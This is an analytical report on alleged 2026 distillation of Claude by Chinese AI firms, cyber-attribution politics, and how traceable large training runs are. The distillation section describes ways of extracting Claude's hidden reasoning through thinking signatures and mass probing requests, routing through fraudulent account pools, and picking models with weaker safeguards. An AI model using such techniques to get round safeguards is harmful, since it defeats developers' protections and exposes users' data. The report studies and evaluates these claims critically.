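| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Added a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning |
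| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed its customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with selected customers' requests |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracted Claude's reasoning, then used Claude to clean it |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its users' conversations through Claude |
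| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought other people's conversations with Claude |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Ran a reselling service through a shell company |

The totals cover such different periods that they are a poor guide to who was most active. DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with about 1.6 million for Alibaba if Anthropic counted three full months. Alibaba's total also overlaps with the figure in the June letter, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

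### Did the extraction happen?

The strongest evidence that someone was collecting training data is the effort that went into getting Claude's reasoning. Anthropic explains that Claude returns a "thinking signature" with its answer instead of its raw reasoning, and Anthropic's servers use the signature to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved the signature, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. Another operator sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract the reasoning, and then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A security researcher might run such a test, but would have no reason to go on extracting reasoning on an industrial scale.

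Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Anthropic published totals, descriptions of methods and a few sample techniques. In February it printed an approximation of a typical prompt, which asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and would look harmless on its own. It hasn't published the account records, internet addresses or metadata that connect the requests to companies. The September report lists domains, a network address and app names that other investigators can look up in a case about fraudulent dating apps, but it has no such list for the distillation cases. Anthropic may have good reasons to withhold these details, since they would help the operators avoid detection and could expose innocent customers.

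The accusation that Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude is easier to test than most. A tester could have sent Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot, a long random string of characters and asked Anthropic whether the string had reached its servers. A match would almost certainly not have been a coincidence. The test would work only while Moonshot was still forwarding requests, and it might take many attempts if Moonshot forwarded only some of them.

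The advisory provides less independent confirmation than a reader might expect from three agencies. SecureWorld notes that it cites industry disclosures about networks of tens of thousands of accounts. The advisory's account of MiniMax's 24-hour switch also matches what Anthropic had published in February, so the two accounts count as one observation. The agencies must have had sources besides Anthropic, because Anthropic's logs couldn't have shown which OpenAI models StepFun was using. But they don't say which claims came from companies and which came from their own intelligence.

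### Who was responsible?

Transfer stations make distillation harder to link to a company because many customers share them. In February Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. In September it found that some of the accounts it associated with Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. When customers share a pool of accounts, a given account is about equally likely to carry a request from any of them, so identifying the account does little to show which customer sent the request (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). The investigator then has to attribute individual requests by their content or metadata, and the accuracy of a total like 151 million depends on those attributions.

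When a developer forwards its customers' requests, their content can identify the developer. Anthropic found requests from people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi, including an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company who revealed internal code and passwords. Only Moonshot, or a service that sold access to its models, could have forwarded those requests.

The published case against MiniMax's shell company is weaker. Anthropic observes that the service sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, and infers that MiniMax set it up to harvest conversations. A reseller who only wanted money would offer much the same selection, because customers in China can buy Chinese models directly. The hidden ownership is more suspicious, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it found out.

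Xiaomi's alleged motive is also uncertain. Anthropic thinks Xiaomi, which had tested Hunter Alpha anonymously that March, may have offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to collect conversations for distillation. Most of the requests to Claude began as the trial was ending. That timing would fit a plan made in advance, but it would fit equally well if Xiaomi ran an ordinary promotion and then found a use for the data.

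A company that buys saved Claude conversations from a reseller may leave no accounts to trace, because it never has to contact Claude. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this route as much harder to stop than direct querying. SenseTime allegedly bought conversations this way but also used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, which is probably how Anthropic found out.

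Mistaken attribution could also harm ordinary customers. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A research group wrongly grouped with these suspects might receive worse answers for months without learning that anyone suspected it.

### Dates and models that don't fit

The advisory's section on DeepSeek states that the company drew on twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Anyone can check this claim, and it is inconsistent with the release dates of the following four models.

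| Model | Part in the alleged distillation | Released |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Trained on the answers | December 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Trained on the answers | January 2025 |
| GPT-5 | Supplied answers | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Supplied answers | September 2025 |

DeepSeek can't have trained the original V3 or R1 on the answers of models that came out more than six months after R1. Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the advisory's own period ended. Even Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out too late, in February 2025, a month after R1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the only models on the list that were clearly available before V3.

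The agencies may have meant the updated versions of both models that DeepSeek released during 2025. In that case, answers from GPT-5 could have gone into a late version of V3, although "mid-2025" would still be wrong. Another possibility is that someone compiled a list of every American model that DeepSeek's accounts had ever queried and attached it to DeepSeek's two most famous products.

The mismatch shows that the claim is false as written and that nobody checked it against public release dates before publication. That is a reason to be more cautious about the lists for the other five companies, which are harder to check. The mismatch doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent, because DeepSeek could have trained V3 on GPT-4o's answers, and Anthropic's 2026 evidence doesn't depend on what happened in 2024.

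It does weaken one of the agencies' arguments. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on the original V3, so answers from models released later can't have made that training run cheaper. The argument would have to rest on the few listed models that existed when V3 was trained.

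A second claim, that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train its model Kimi K3, fits poorly with Anthropic's account. Anthropic wrote that only one of the distillation cases in its September report involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and Fable 5 was then among its strongest models. It describes only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu, which gave up. It says Moonshot mainly used Opus, a different Claude model. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic left out, or Moonshot's may be the one Fable or Mythos case that Anthropic mentioned, but little public evidence supports the claim about K3. Kratsios had made the same charge over the summer. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers were objecting to the lack of evidence and that some credited K3's own technical innovations.

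### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The advisory's strategic claim is cautious. The agencies wrote that the six companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent on the scale in *ICD 203*. The agencies give no confidence level for this judgment, so readers don't know whether it rests on intercepted messages or on the assumption that Beijing must have noticed. SecureWorld points out that the advisory presents no direct evidence that the state directed the companies, and that it infers the government's awareness.

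It is also unclear what Chinese officials allegedly knew. They could easily have known that Chinese developers learn from American models, since engineers discuss it openly. Knowing about the false identities and stolen credit cards would be more serious. A government that knows about a practice and does nothing is only tolerating it, which is near the bottom of Healey's scale of state responsibility. In CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the claim became that China's leaders tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it, which is a step higher on the scale.

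Some of Anthropic's evidence suggests that the Chinese government did not know that Moonshot and DeepSeek were forwarding users' requests to an American company. One user whose requests Moonshot forwarded was probably affiliated with China's military and was analysing footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military facilities. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police force. Beijing is unlikely to have knowingly let such data leave for an American company. Officials could still have known about the distillation.

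### The replies from China

China's foreign ministry answered the advisory the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributing China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The ministry urged the United States to stop making unfounded accusations, but the quoted remarks didn't address any particular company, account or date. China also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale.

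DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the advisory. Alibaba had not answered Reuters or the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* in June either. Huawei, by contrast, denied within a day that it had copied Alibaba's Qwen. The silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company that expects sanctions or lawsuits may say nothing on its lawyers' advice even if it is innocent.

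Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, who called the charge against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian is a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused less than three months later. His main argument was that the whole industry uses distillation, which defends the practice but leaves open whether Alibaba ran the accounts.

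### Was it wrong?

Anthropic and the agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but they object to the scale and to how the Chinese companies got the answers. The agencies accuse them of violating American firms' terms of use. CyberScoop described this as "illegally" distilling models, but breaking a contract isn't necessarily a crime. Anthropic also argues that distillation undermines export controls, but Osmonbekov reported in June that the controls did not cover unauthorised distillation.

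The methods also differ in how serious they are. Opening accounts with stolen credit cards is fraud almost everywhere, whatever the user does with the answers. Anthropic says the transfer stations often do this, but a developer that buys access from one may not know. Sharing a premium subscription among colleagues is at most a breach of contract. A company that buys saved conversations may have no contract with Anthropic that forbids it, though the people who wrote those conversations often never agreed to the sale.

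Forwarding customers' requests would be wrong even if Anthropic had no objection to distillation, because the developers' customers didn't know that another company was reading their data. Anthropic thinks the forwarding probably breaks both privacy laws and the developers' own terms.

Critics also question whether American developers are entitled to complain. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training. The settlement is relevant to how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but not to whether its logs are accurate.

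### Why extraction doesn't show that a model is dangerous

To call a model dangerous because of distillation, an accuser has to show that the developer trained it on the extracted answers, that the training gave it a dangerous ability, and that its safeguards don't prevent misuse. Logs of the extraction are good evidence that the developer tried to train on the answers, but much weaker evidence for the other two claims. The logs also include requests that may never have supplied training examples. Zhipu, for example, used most of its 3 million exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

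The agencies infer from the "sheer scale" of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' work, but scale alone can't show that. Billions of tokens are a small fraction of the trillions that developers use in pre-training. But a small amount of good data can matter a lot in the later stages. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, explains that a model fine-tuned on strong examples can solve more of the problems in the next stage, where training rewards correct solutions. The early gain then grows as the model learns from harder problems. Only the developers could measure the effect of distillation properly, by training the same model with and without the extracted answers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measures how much China's wider AI sector depends on distillation.

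Anthropic also argues more directly that distillation is dangerous. It reports that in its own experiments, distillation from a frontier model could help another model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. It adds that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the new model. The report gives no figures for these experiments and describes no tests of the accused companies' models. If the argument is right, it also applies to any other method of improving a model's reasoning, including a company's own research. A developer can also train its own safeguards into a distilled model, so whether Kimi or Qwen refuses to help with a weapon can't be inferred from distillation and has to be tested.

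Zhipu's campaign comes closest to evidence of a dangerous aim. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu allegedly turned public lists of software flaws into hacking exercises and collected solutions from another American developer's AI, using Claude mainly to grade the results. Its staff had first tried Anthropic's Fable, then moved to other models whose safeguards they judged weaker. But companies that defend networks also want a model with these skills, and Zhipu may have failed to produce one. Testing GLM 5.3 on new hacking exercises would show how capable it is, and would not require Anthropic's logs.

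## Political selectivity in naming culprits, and proposed remedies

The three American agencies that publicly accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026 could instead have complained to Beijing privately, or kept quiet and gone on watching. Every government that identifies a culprit has this choice, and its reasons for going public often have little to do with how good its evidence is. Public accusations alone therefore give a distorted picture of who does what.

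### Finding a culprit and deciding to name one

In April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught four members of Russia's GRU in a car parked near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The car contained equipment for breaking into the organisation's network, which made attribution unusually easy. The Dutch expelled the four men at once but didn't announce the operation until 4 October, almost six months later, the same day they issued a joint statement with Britain and the United States announced new charges.

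Egloff and Smeets use this case to illustrate their framework for deciding whether to publish. They start with the government's goal. It may want to show which behaviour it considers unacceptable, deter the culprit, or warn potential victims, who tend to repair a flaw faster once they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using it. It may also want to cause "friction" by forcing hackers to replace tools that everyone can now recognise. An accusation can also bring allies together and help an intelligence agency justify its budget.

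An accusation can achieve one of these goals and fail at another. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University team that studied disclosures about nine hacking groups. The team concluded that the disclosures "unequivocally failed" if their purpose was deterrence, but the groups did pause their operations.

Four sets of conditions then make publication more or less attractive.

| Condition | Reasons to publish | Reasons to stay silent |
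|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Near certainty about the culprit; costly secret tools that publicity would ruin | A source that the accusation would expose |
| Severity | Serious damage; a culprit that cares about its reputation | Ordinary spying; a culprit that wants attention |
| Geopolitical situation | A hostile state; allies ready to join in | A friendly state; delicate negotiations |
| Follow-up | Sanctions or charges at hand | No useful response; a trial that the accusation might prejudice |

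Only the certainty about the culprit bears on whether the accusation is true. The other considerations concern what the accuser stands to gain or lose, and the losses can be hard to foresee. Some analysts think Iran expanded its online influence operations after seeing how much attention American accusations brought to Russia's.

### Who accuses whom

*Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) analysed state-sponsored operations from January 2015 to March 2020. Accusers blamed China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for 75 percent of them. The American government and American companies made the most accusations, and other members of the Five Eyes alliance often joined in these accusations. EuRepoC also finds that most attributions are to those four countries and that Americans make the most attributions.

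Private accusers, mainly security companies and news organisations, made 65 percent of the attributions that Derian-Toth and colleagues counted. Governments made 25 percent, and both made the remaining 10 percent. In *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues examined 82 incidents from 2016 to early 2018. Private accusers alone attributed 12 incidents in 2016 and 26 in 2017, while governments alone attributed seven in each year. The two studies are not independent, because both used a tracker of English-language reports compiled by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

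Security companies have their own reasons to be selective. They publish reports partly to advertise their services, and they mostly see the networks of customers who can pay. Research that Egloff and Smeets cite found that these companies under-report attacks on civil society groups, which can seldom pay for their services. A company may also prefer not to accuse a government that it hopes to sell to. The location of a company's headquarters also affects the data. Slovakia has the largest share of attributions in the European Union because one large security company is based there.

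Governments rarely accuse their allies, although Egloff and Smeets write that allies hack each other all the time, mostly to spy. Canada's signals intelligence agency tracked a hacking group that it suspected of working for French intelligence. The agency never accused France publicly, and its suspicion became known only because Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked a document about it.

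Governments also go easy on spying in general. Siebens and Pytlak (2025) explain in *Beyond Denial* that states avoid harsh penalties for espionage because they don't want to face the same penalties for their own spying. In 2015, after hackers stole the personnel records of millions of American officials, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect. He added that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese" and that the United States would probably have done the same.

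### China's accusations against the NSA

China left this kind of accusation to others until September 2022, when a government computer-virus centre and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does aerospace and military research. They said the hackers had kept American office hours, taken American public holidays off and used American keyboard settings. Most of the tools matched or resembled ones that an anonymous group had leaked from the NSA a few years earlier.

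In April 2025 police in Harbin offered rewards for information about three people they described as NSA employees, whom they accused of attacking the Asian Winter Games there. In October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's standard time. It said the hackers had begun in 2022 by exploiting a flaw in the messaging service of a foreign phone brand, and had later used 42 different tools.

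The evidence in the university case was much like Mandiant's evidence against APT1, and a forger with the leaked tools could have produced much of it. The accusation is still plausible, since spying on foreign networks is the NSA's job. The Harbin police named individuals but didn't publish evidence that would let outsiders link those people to the attack. China is also selective, and has formally accused mainly the United States and Taiwan.

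### Do some states attack more, or do accusers name them more readily?

The number of public accusations against a state depends on how many operations it runs, how many of those investigators trace to it, and how many of those they publish. Suppose state A runs 100 operations and state B runs 50, and investigators trace half of each. If they publish 80 percent of their findings about A but only 16 percent of those about B, the public will hear of 40 operations by A and four by B. A state that was twice as active will appear ten times as active. (These numbers are invented.)

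Differences in publication alone are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Out of every 100 operations in the data of Derian-Toth and colleagues, accusers blamed 75 on China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and 25 on others. If they blamed the right states, the true share of those four could be half only if the data missed 50 operations by others, two-thirds of the others' total, and none by the four. That is possible for espionage but much less likely for sabotage. SWP (2024) notes that sabotage has been a focus of public attribution, partly because its effects are visible. A government can hide a stolen file more easily than a power cut, so the record of sabotage is probably more complete.

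There is also good evidence that accusers treat states differently. China's accusations against the United States multiplied after 2022 because China had become better at detecting intrusions and more willing to publicise them. Nothing suggests that American spying on China began then. Stuxnet did visible physical damage, and press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel, yet America's allies never formally accused either country. Companies outside the Western alliance also find different culprits. The Russian company Kaspersky published research on a group that others have tied to the NSA and on the suspected French group that Canada had kept quiet about.

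The best test for political selectivity would take similar operations, such as attempts to spy on foreign ministries, and compare the share of an investigator's findings about each state that it published. If a company published 60 percent of the operations it traced to China and 60 percent of those it traced to France, its publishing habits wouldn't explain a gap between the two countries in its public reports. If it published only 10 percent of the French operations, those habits would explain much of the gap. Public datasets can't provide this comparison because they leave out whatever investigators kept to themselves. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, for example, covers 3,416 incidents but draws on public information. The test would require companies to open their private files to researchers and governments to show classified ones to an auditor.

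Selectivity doesn't necessarily make an accusation less reliable. Suppose a government would publicly accuse a hostile state in 80 percent of the cases in which that state was guilty and 4 percent of those in which it was innocent. For an ally, the figures are 10 percent and 0.5 percent. An accusation has a likelihood ratio of 20 in both cases, so it is equally strong evidence against either state. But silence is much stronger evidence of innocence for the hostile state than for the ally. If the government says nothing about the hostile state, the likelihood ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.21, which cuts the odds of guilt by almost a factor of five. For the ally, it is 0.90 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.90, which hardly changes the odds.

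### Chinese and American views

*Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a joint volume from the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, sets out both countries' complaints in this dispute.

The Chinese contributors object to a double standard. Lu Chuanying writes that the United States denounces kinds of spying that it has never given up, and sometimes charges foreign officers under domestic law for work that international law doesn't clearly forbid. Lu also complains about accusations by companies and journalists. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that China had planted spying hardware in Supermicro equipment. Apple told Congress that the story was false, but the damage to China's reputation remained. Answering every such story takes China a great deal of effort, but ignoring them makes it look as if it has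 no answer.

Jon Bateman, one of the American contributors, found no public attribution by the US government that had later proved wrong. Bateman argues that leaks, whistle-blowers and contradictory reports from companies would make a false attribution hard to sustain. This is some evidence of honesty, but it is limited because errors are harder to discover when the basis for an attribution is secret. Bateman mentions a partial exception from 2020, when Trump administration officials publicly denied that Russia was supporting the president's re-election, although intelligence analysts had concluded that it was.

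Americans also reply that China controls its own networks closely enough to know whether an accusation is true, so publishing more evidence would mainly teach its hackers how to avoid detection. That may be true of the Chinese government, but it doesn't help a reader in Brazil or India decide whom to believe.

The contributors from both countries recommended testing a system in which the accuser would share its concerns privately, and the accused state would investigate and report what it had done. If nothing improved within an agreed period, the accuser could go public. One model is a 1972 agreement under which American and Soviet officials met every year to discuss dangerous manoeuvres by their ships and aircraft. That arrangement depended on each side being able to see if the other's ships had changed their behaviour, which is harder with hackers.

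### A rule that accusations need evidence

United Nations expert groups on cyber security have repeatedly written that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated". CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* explains that all UN members endorsed a wider set of norms for state behaviour in 2021, which made those norms politically binding, but that agreement alone has not been enough in practice.

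The wording doesn't specify how much evidence an accuser needs or who is entitled to see it. China and Russia have pressed for accusers to substantiate their claims, while the United States and Britain hold that international law doesn't require them to disclose their evidence. Both positions suit the countries that hold them, since Western governments make most accusations and have the most sources to protect.

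Fan Yang, a legal scholar who contributed to the volume by Levite and colleagues, proposes a more exact standard. International courts have used several levels of proof, from evidence that indicates guilt to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Fan suggests that a public accusation against a state should normally be "clear and convincing", meaning substantially more likely true than not, and should include enough evidence for others to cross-check. A state that wanted to use force in response would need stronger evidence than one that only wanted to protest. Fan also thinks a state may be held responsible for a false accusation, which at present has very few consequences for the accuser.

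A strict standard would reduce the number of accusations and delay the rest. Fan accepts this, citing the American legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr, who prefers a few credible accusations to many doubtful ones. But the standard would also protect the most careful hackers, who leave the least evidence that a government can safely publish.

Kuehn, Decker and Rauhut want accusers to be more open about both their process and their evidence, and Kaspersky has called for more transparent technical attribution. Siebens and Pytlak, in a report Microsoft funded, recommend common standards of evidence. A published standard could be useful even without a treaty, because readers could check each accusation against it.

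### Proposals for an independent body

Several groups have proposed an international organisation to judge the evidence. Grindal and colleagues compare four of these proposals, from the Atlantic Council, Microsoft, the research organisation RAND, and the Russian analysts Elena Chernenko, Oleg Demidov and Fyodor Lukyanov.

| Proposal | Who would run it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council, 2014 | Governments | Judge attacks serious enough to count as armed conflict, with enforcement to follow |
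| Microsoft, 2016 | Governments and companies, with academics and civil society | Investigate attacks and share information |
| RAND, 2017 | Experts independent of governments | Investigate and publish findings, without enforcing them |
| Chernenko and colleagues, 2018 | An independent international court | Settle cyber conflicts between governments |

*Stateless Attribution*, a RAND study by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, makes the proposal that goes furthest in keeping governments out. The Internet Governance Project (2017), a research group that supports the idea, highlights the study's call for members from both sides of geopolitical divides, so that no one could easily dismiss the findings as politically motivated. Microsoft commissioned the study and had already made its own proposal for an attribution body. It had a commercial interest in reducing attacks on its software, an interest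 its customers shared.

Excluding governments would protect the consortium from their pressure but also deprive it of their intelligence. The consortium could still match malware and trace servers, much as security companies do, but it would find it much harder to show who gave the order. A government could submit secret evidence, but the consortium would then have to trust that government or publish a conclusion it couldn't explain.

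### The chemical weapons investigators

The OPCW's experience shows that an international body can name a culprit but will meet considerable resistance. The OPCW has its own laboratory and a network of more than 20 certified laboratories in different countries. It splits samples from an alleged attack between laboratories and includes control samples, so that no single country's scientists decide the result. After a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018, the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent, which is technical attribution, but left strategic attribution, the accusation against Russia, to Britain.

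In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria's civil war. The team blamed Islamic State for some attacks and the Syrian government for others, including a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In June 2018 OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify culprits itself. This avoided the Russian veto, but the political division behind it remained.

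The most serious dispute was over an attack on the Syrian city of Douma in April 2018. Leaked documents showed that two OPCW inspectors disagreed with the official investigation, and one had argued that the two gas cylinders were probably placed by hand rather than dropped from the air. The OPCW replied that the inspectors had incomplete information. In January 2023 its investigators found "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people. Russia and Syria rejected the finding.

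The investigators' work didn't make everyone agree, but it gave critics long, published reports to dispute, with stated methods and a stated standard of proof. Most governments offered much less over NotPetya.

### Why no cyber body exists

The OPCW enforces a treaty in which nearly every country has promised never to use chemical weapons. No comparable treaty bans hacking, and most capable states want to continue spying. Grindal and colleagues ask why a country would pay for an organisation that might expose its own espionage. The countries best able to investigate also need a shared body least. They can already identify many culprits, and under a shared body they would lose the freedom to decide which ones to name.

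Companies have a similar reason to stay out, because they sell the information the body would need. Grindal and colleagues think the body would probably have to pay them. If every member must agree on a finding, the accused state or its allies can block it, but if a majority is enough, the losing side can call the body partisan. A more basic dispute, over the proposed rules themselves, had already helped stop the UN's expert group from agreeing on a report in 2017. Cuba's representative objected that the rules would legitimise punishment by states claiming to be victims, and the American representative replied that those who rejected the rules wanted to act without limits.

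Private attribution also made the need for an attribution body less urgent. A victim can hire a security company within days to find out who attacked it. The accused would not accept the company's verdict, but no proposed body could guarantee acceptance either.

### When the accuser competes with the accused

Conflicts of interest are more direct in AI than in most hacking cases. A hospital that reports an intrusion doesn't compete with the hackers, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distillation, and also holds the best evidence. It would gain from tighter export controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. The American government has a similar interest in keeping its country's lead. Those who deny an accusation can have interests too. Nvidia, for example, makes the chips that were allegedly smuggled into secret data centres, and it said it had no evidence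 of such centres.

An accuser may also be doing something very like what it condemns. If the United States accused a Chinese company of dangerous AI development because of the scale of its training, it would have to explain why larger American projects were acceptable. That gives the accuser a reason to keep the rule vague. Bateman suggests that Washington called NotPetya "reckless", rather than claiming it broke a particular law, partly because the United States may not have wanted to limit its own operations. A government could likewise call a rival's AI development "dangerous" without stating a rule that would limit its own.

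An accusation can be true even when the accuser has something to gain from it. Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed forces when it blamed Russia for NotPetya, but Western governments later reached the same conclusion. Mandiant had services to sell when it identified APT1 as a Chinese military unit, but American prosecutors charged officers of that unit the following year. Companies that invent accusations also risk being sued and losing their customers' trust.

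An accusation deserves less weight when the accuser stands to gain from it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a neutral investigator would publicly accuse a guilty developer 60 percent of the time and an innocent one 2 percent of the time, a likelihood ratio of 30. A competitor looks harder and has more to gain, so it accuses 90 percent of the guilty and 15 percent of the innocent, a ratio of 6. Its accusation would still raise the probability of guilt from 50 to 86 percent, which is a good reason to investigate but a weak basis for sanctions.

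Selective accusations can mislead even when each one is true. Anthropic blocks access from China, so it has reason to look closely at Chinese customers. It could publish how many accounts in other countries it has closed for similar behaviour, including those of American start-ups. If such conduct turned out to be common elsewhere, the accusations against Chinese companies might still be accurate, but they would no longer show that the practice was especially Chinese.

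### Who could check a claim about AI

No existing organisation is responsible for judging accusations about AI projects, but several could check parts of an accusation. Claims about the ancestry of open-weight models are the easiest to check, because any laboratory can repeat the tests. A neutral organiser could copy the OPCW's method by sending the suspect model and several unrelated models, all under neutral names, to laboratories in China, the United States and a third country. If all three laboratories identified the same ancestor, it would be hard to attribute the finding to any one country's politics.

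Government AI institutes have the skills to attribute dangerous AI development, but they are not always neutral. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls. Britain's AI Security Institute is less involved in the dispute between China and the United States, but Britain is a close American ally. The European Commission can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU and can test the models, whatever country they come from, but it has no such power over a project that never enters the European market. The UN's scientific panel on AI has a broader membership, but it reviews research and doesn't investigate companies.

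Account logs are harder to check because companies have good reasons to keep them secret. An auditor acceptable to both sides could examine a random sample under a duty of secrecy, then publish how often the records supported the claimed link to the accused company. The auditor would need to choose the sample, since a company could make a poor method look reliable by picking its best 100 cases. A court could go further by compelling both sides to produce evidence and letting each challenge the other's, but a Chinese company with few American assets might not appear.

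Notifying the developer privately before publishing an accusation would cost much less than setting up a new organisation. The accuser could give the developer its main evidence and a fixed time to respond, then publish the reply with the accusation. This carries little risk for finished events if the accuser has preserved its logs. When a project is still under way, even two weeks' warning could give the developer time to move chips or delete records.

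## Whether large training runs are easier to attribute than intrusions

A large training run leaves physical and financial traces that an intrusion doesn't. A hacker can work with a laptop, a rented server and some software, but anyone who trains a frontier model needs land, electricity, cooling, a huge number of chips and people to look after them. A developer can't hide a large data centre and the substation that powers it, however much warning it gets.

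### Traces of a large run

It is hard to build a large AI data centre in secret. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that a site like Stargate Abilene, which OpenAI uses in Texas, takes a few thousand construction workers about two years to build. Contractors, neighbours and local officials know about such a site long before anyone trains a model there. By contrast, the hackers behind the NotPetya cyberattack prepared it unnoticed.

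AI chips are traceable because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the high-speed memory AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Sales records therefore reveal many of the buyers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that these records would help even against a secret government project, which has probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point. Unlike a hacking tool, which a hacker can copy without its owner noticing, a chip can only be in one place at a time.

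Technicians also have to stay close to the machines. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) use this record in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* to show why a large cluster on the seabed would be impractical. The water would hide most of the heat, but nobody could reach a loose cable to fix it. Building the site would also attract attention, because few shipyards can make large pressure vessels and only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables. Teague and colleagues think an underground site or a disguised factory would be a more likely hiding place.

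### The scale of a run

How visible a run is depends mostly on its size. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers and network. Then

time in seconds = operations ÷ (chips × 4 × 10^14)

power in kilowatts = chips × 1.4

| Operations | Chips | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 100,000 | 290 days | 140 MW |
| 10^27 | 10,000 | 7.9 years | 14 MW |
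| 10^24 | 1,000 | 29 days | 1.4 MW |
| 10^24 | 100,000 | 7 hours | 140 MW |

These assumptions roughly describe Nvidia's H100, a chip that researchers also use as a unit of computing power. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 150 MW, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 130 MW, so 1.4 kW per chip is a reasonable midpoint. The assumed useful speed is about a fifth of the chip's theoretical peak for 8-bit arithmetic, which most frontier runs use. If the real speed were twice as high, each run would take half as long.

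The 290-day run is ten times California's legal threshold for a "frontier" model. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, its data centre would cost about $4.2 billion. The 29-day run is at the draft treaty's threshold for banning training. Its data centre would cost about $42 million and draw 1.4 MW, as many ordinary businesses do.

Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually pick out data centres that draw more than 10 MW, unless someone has deliberately hidden them. A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers that would look odd beside any other building of that size. A 1 MW data centre can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample,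 and an intelligence agency may do better, but the difference in cooling equipment is a sound physical reason to expect smaller data centres to be harder to find.

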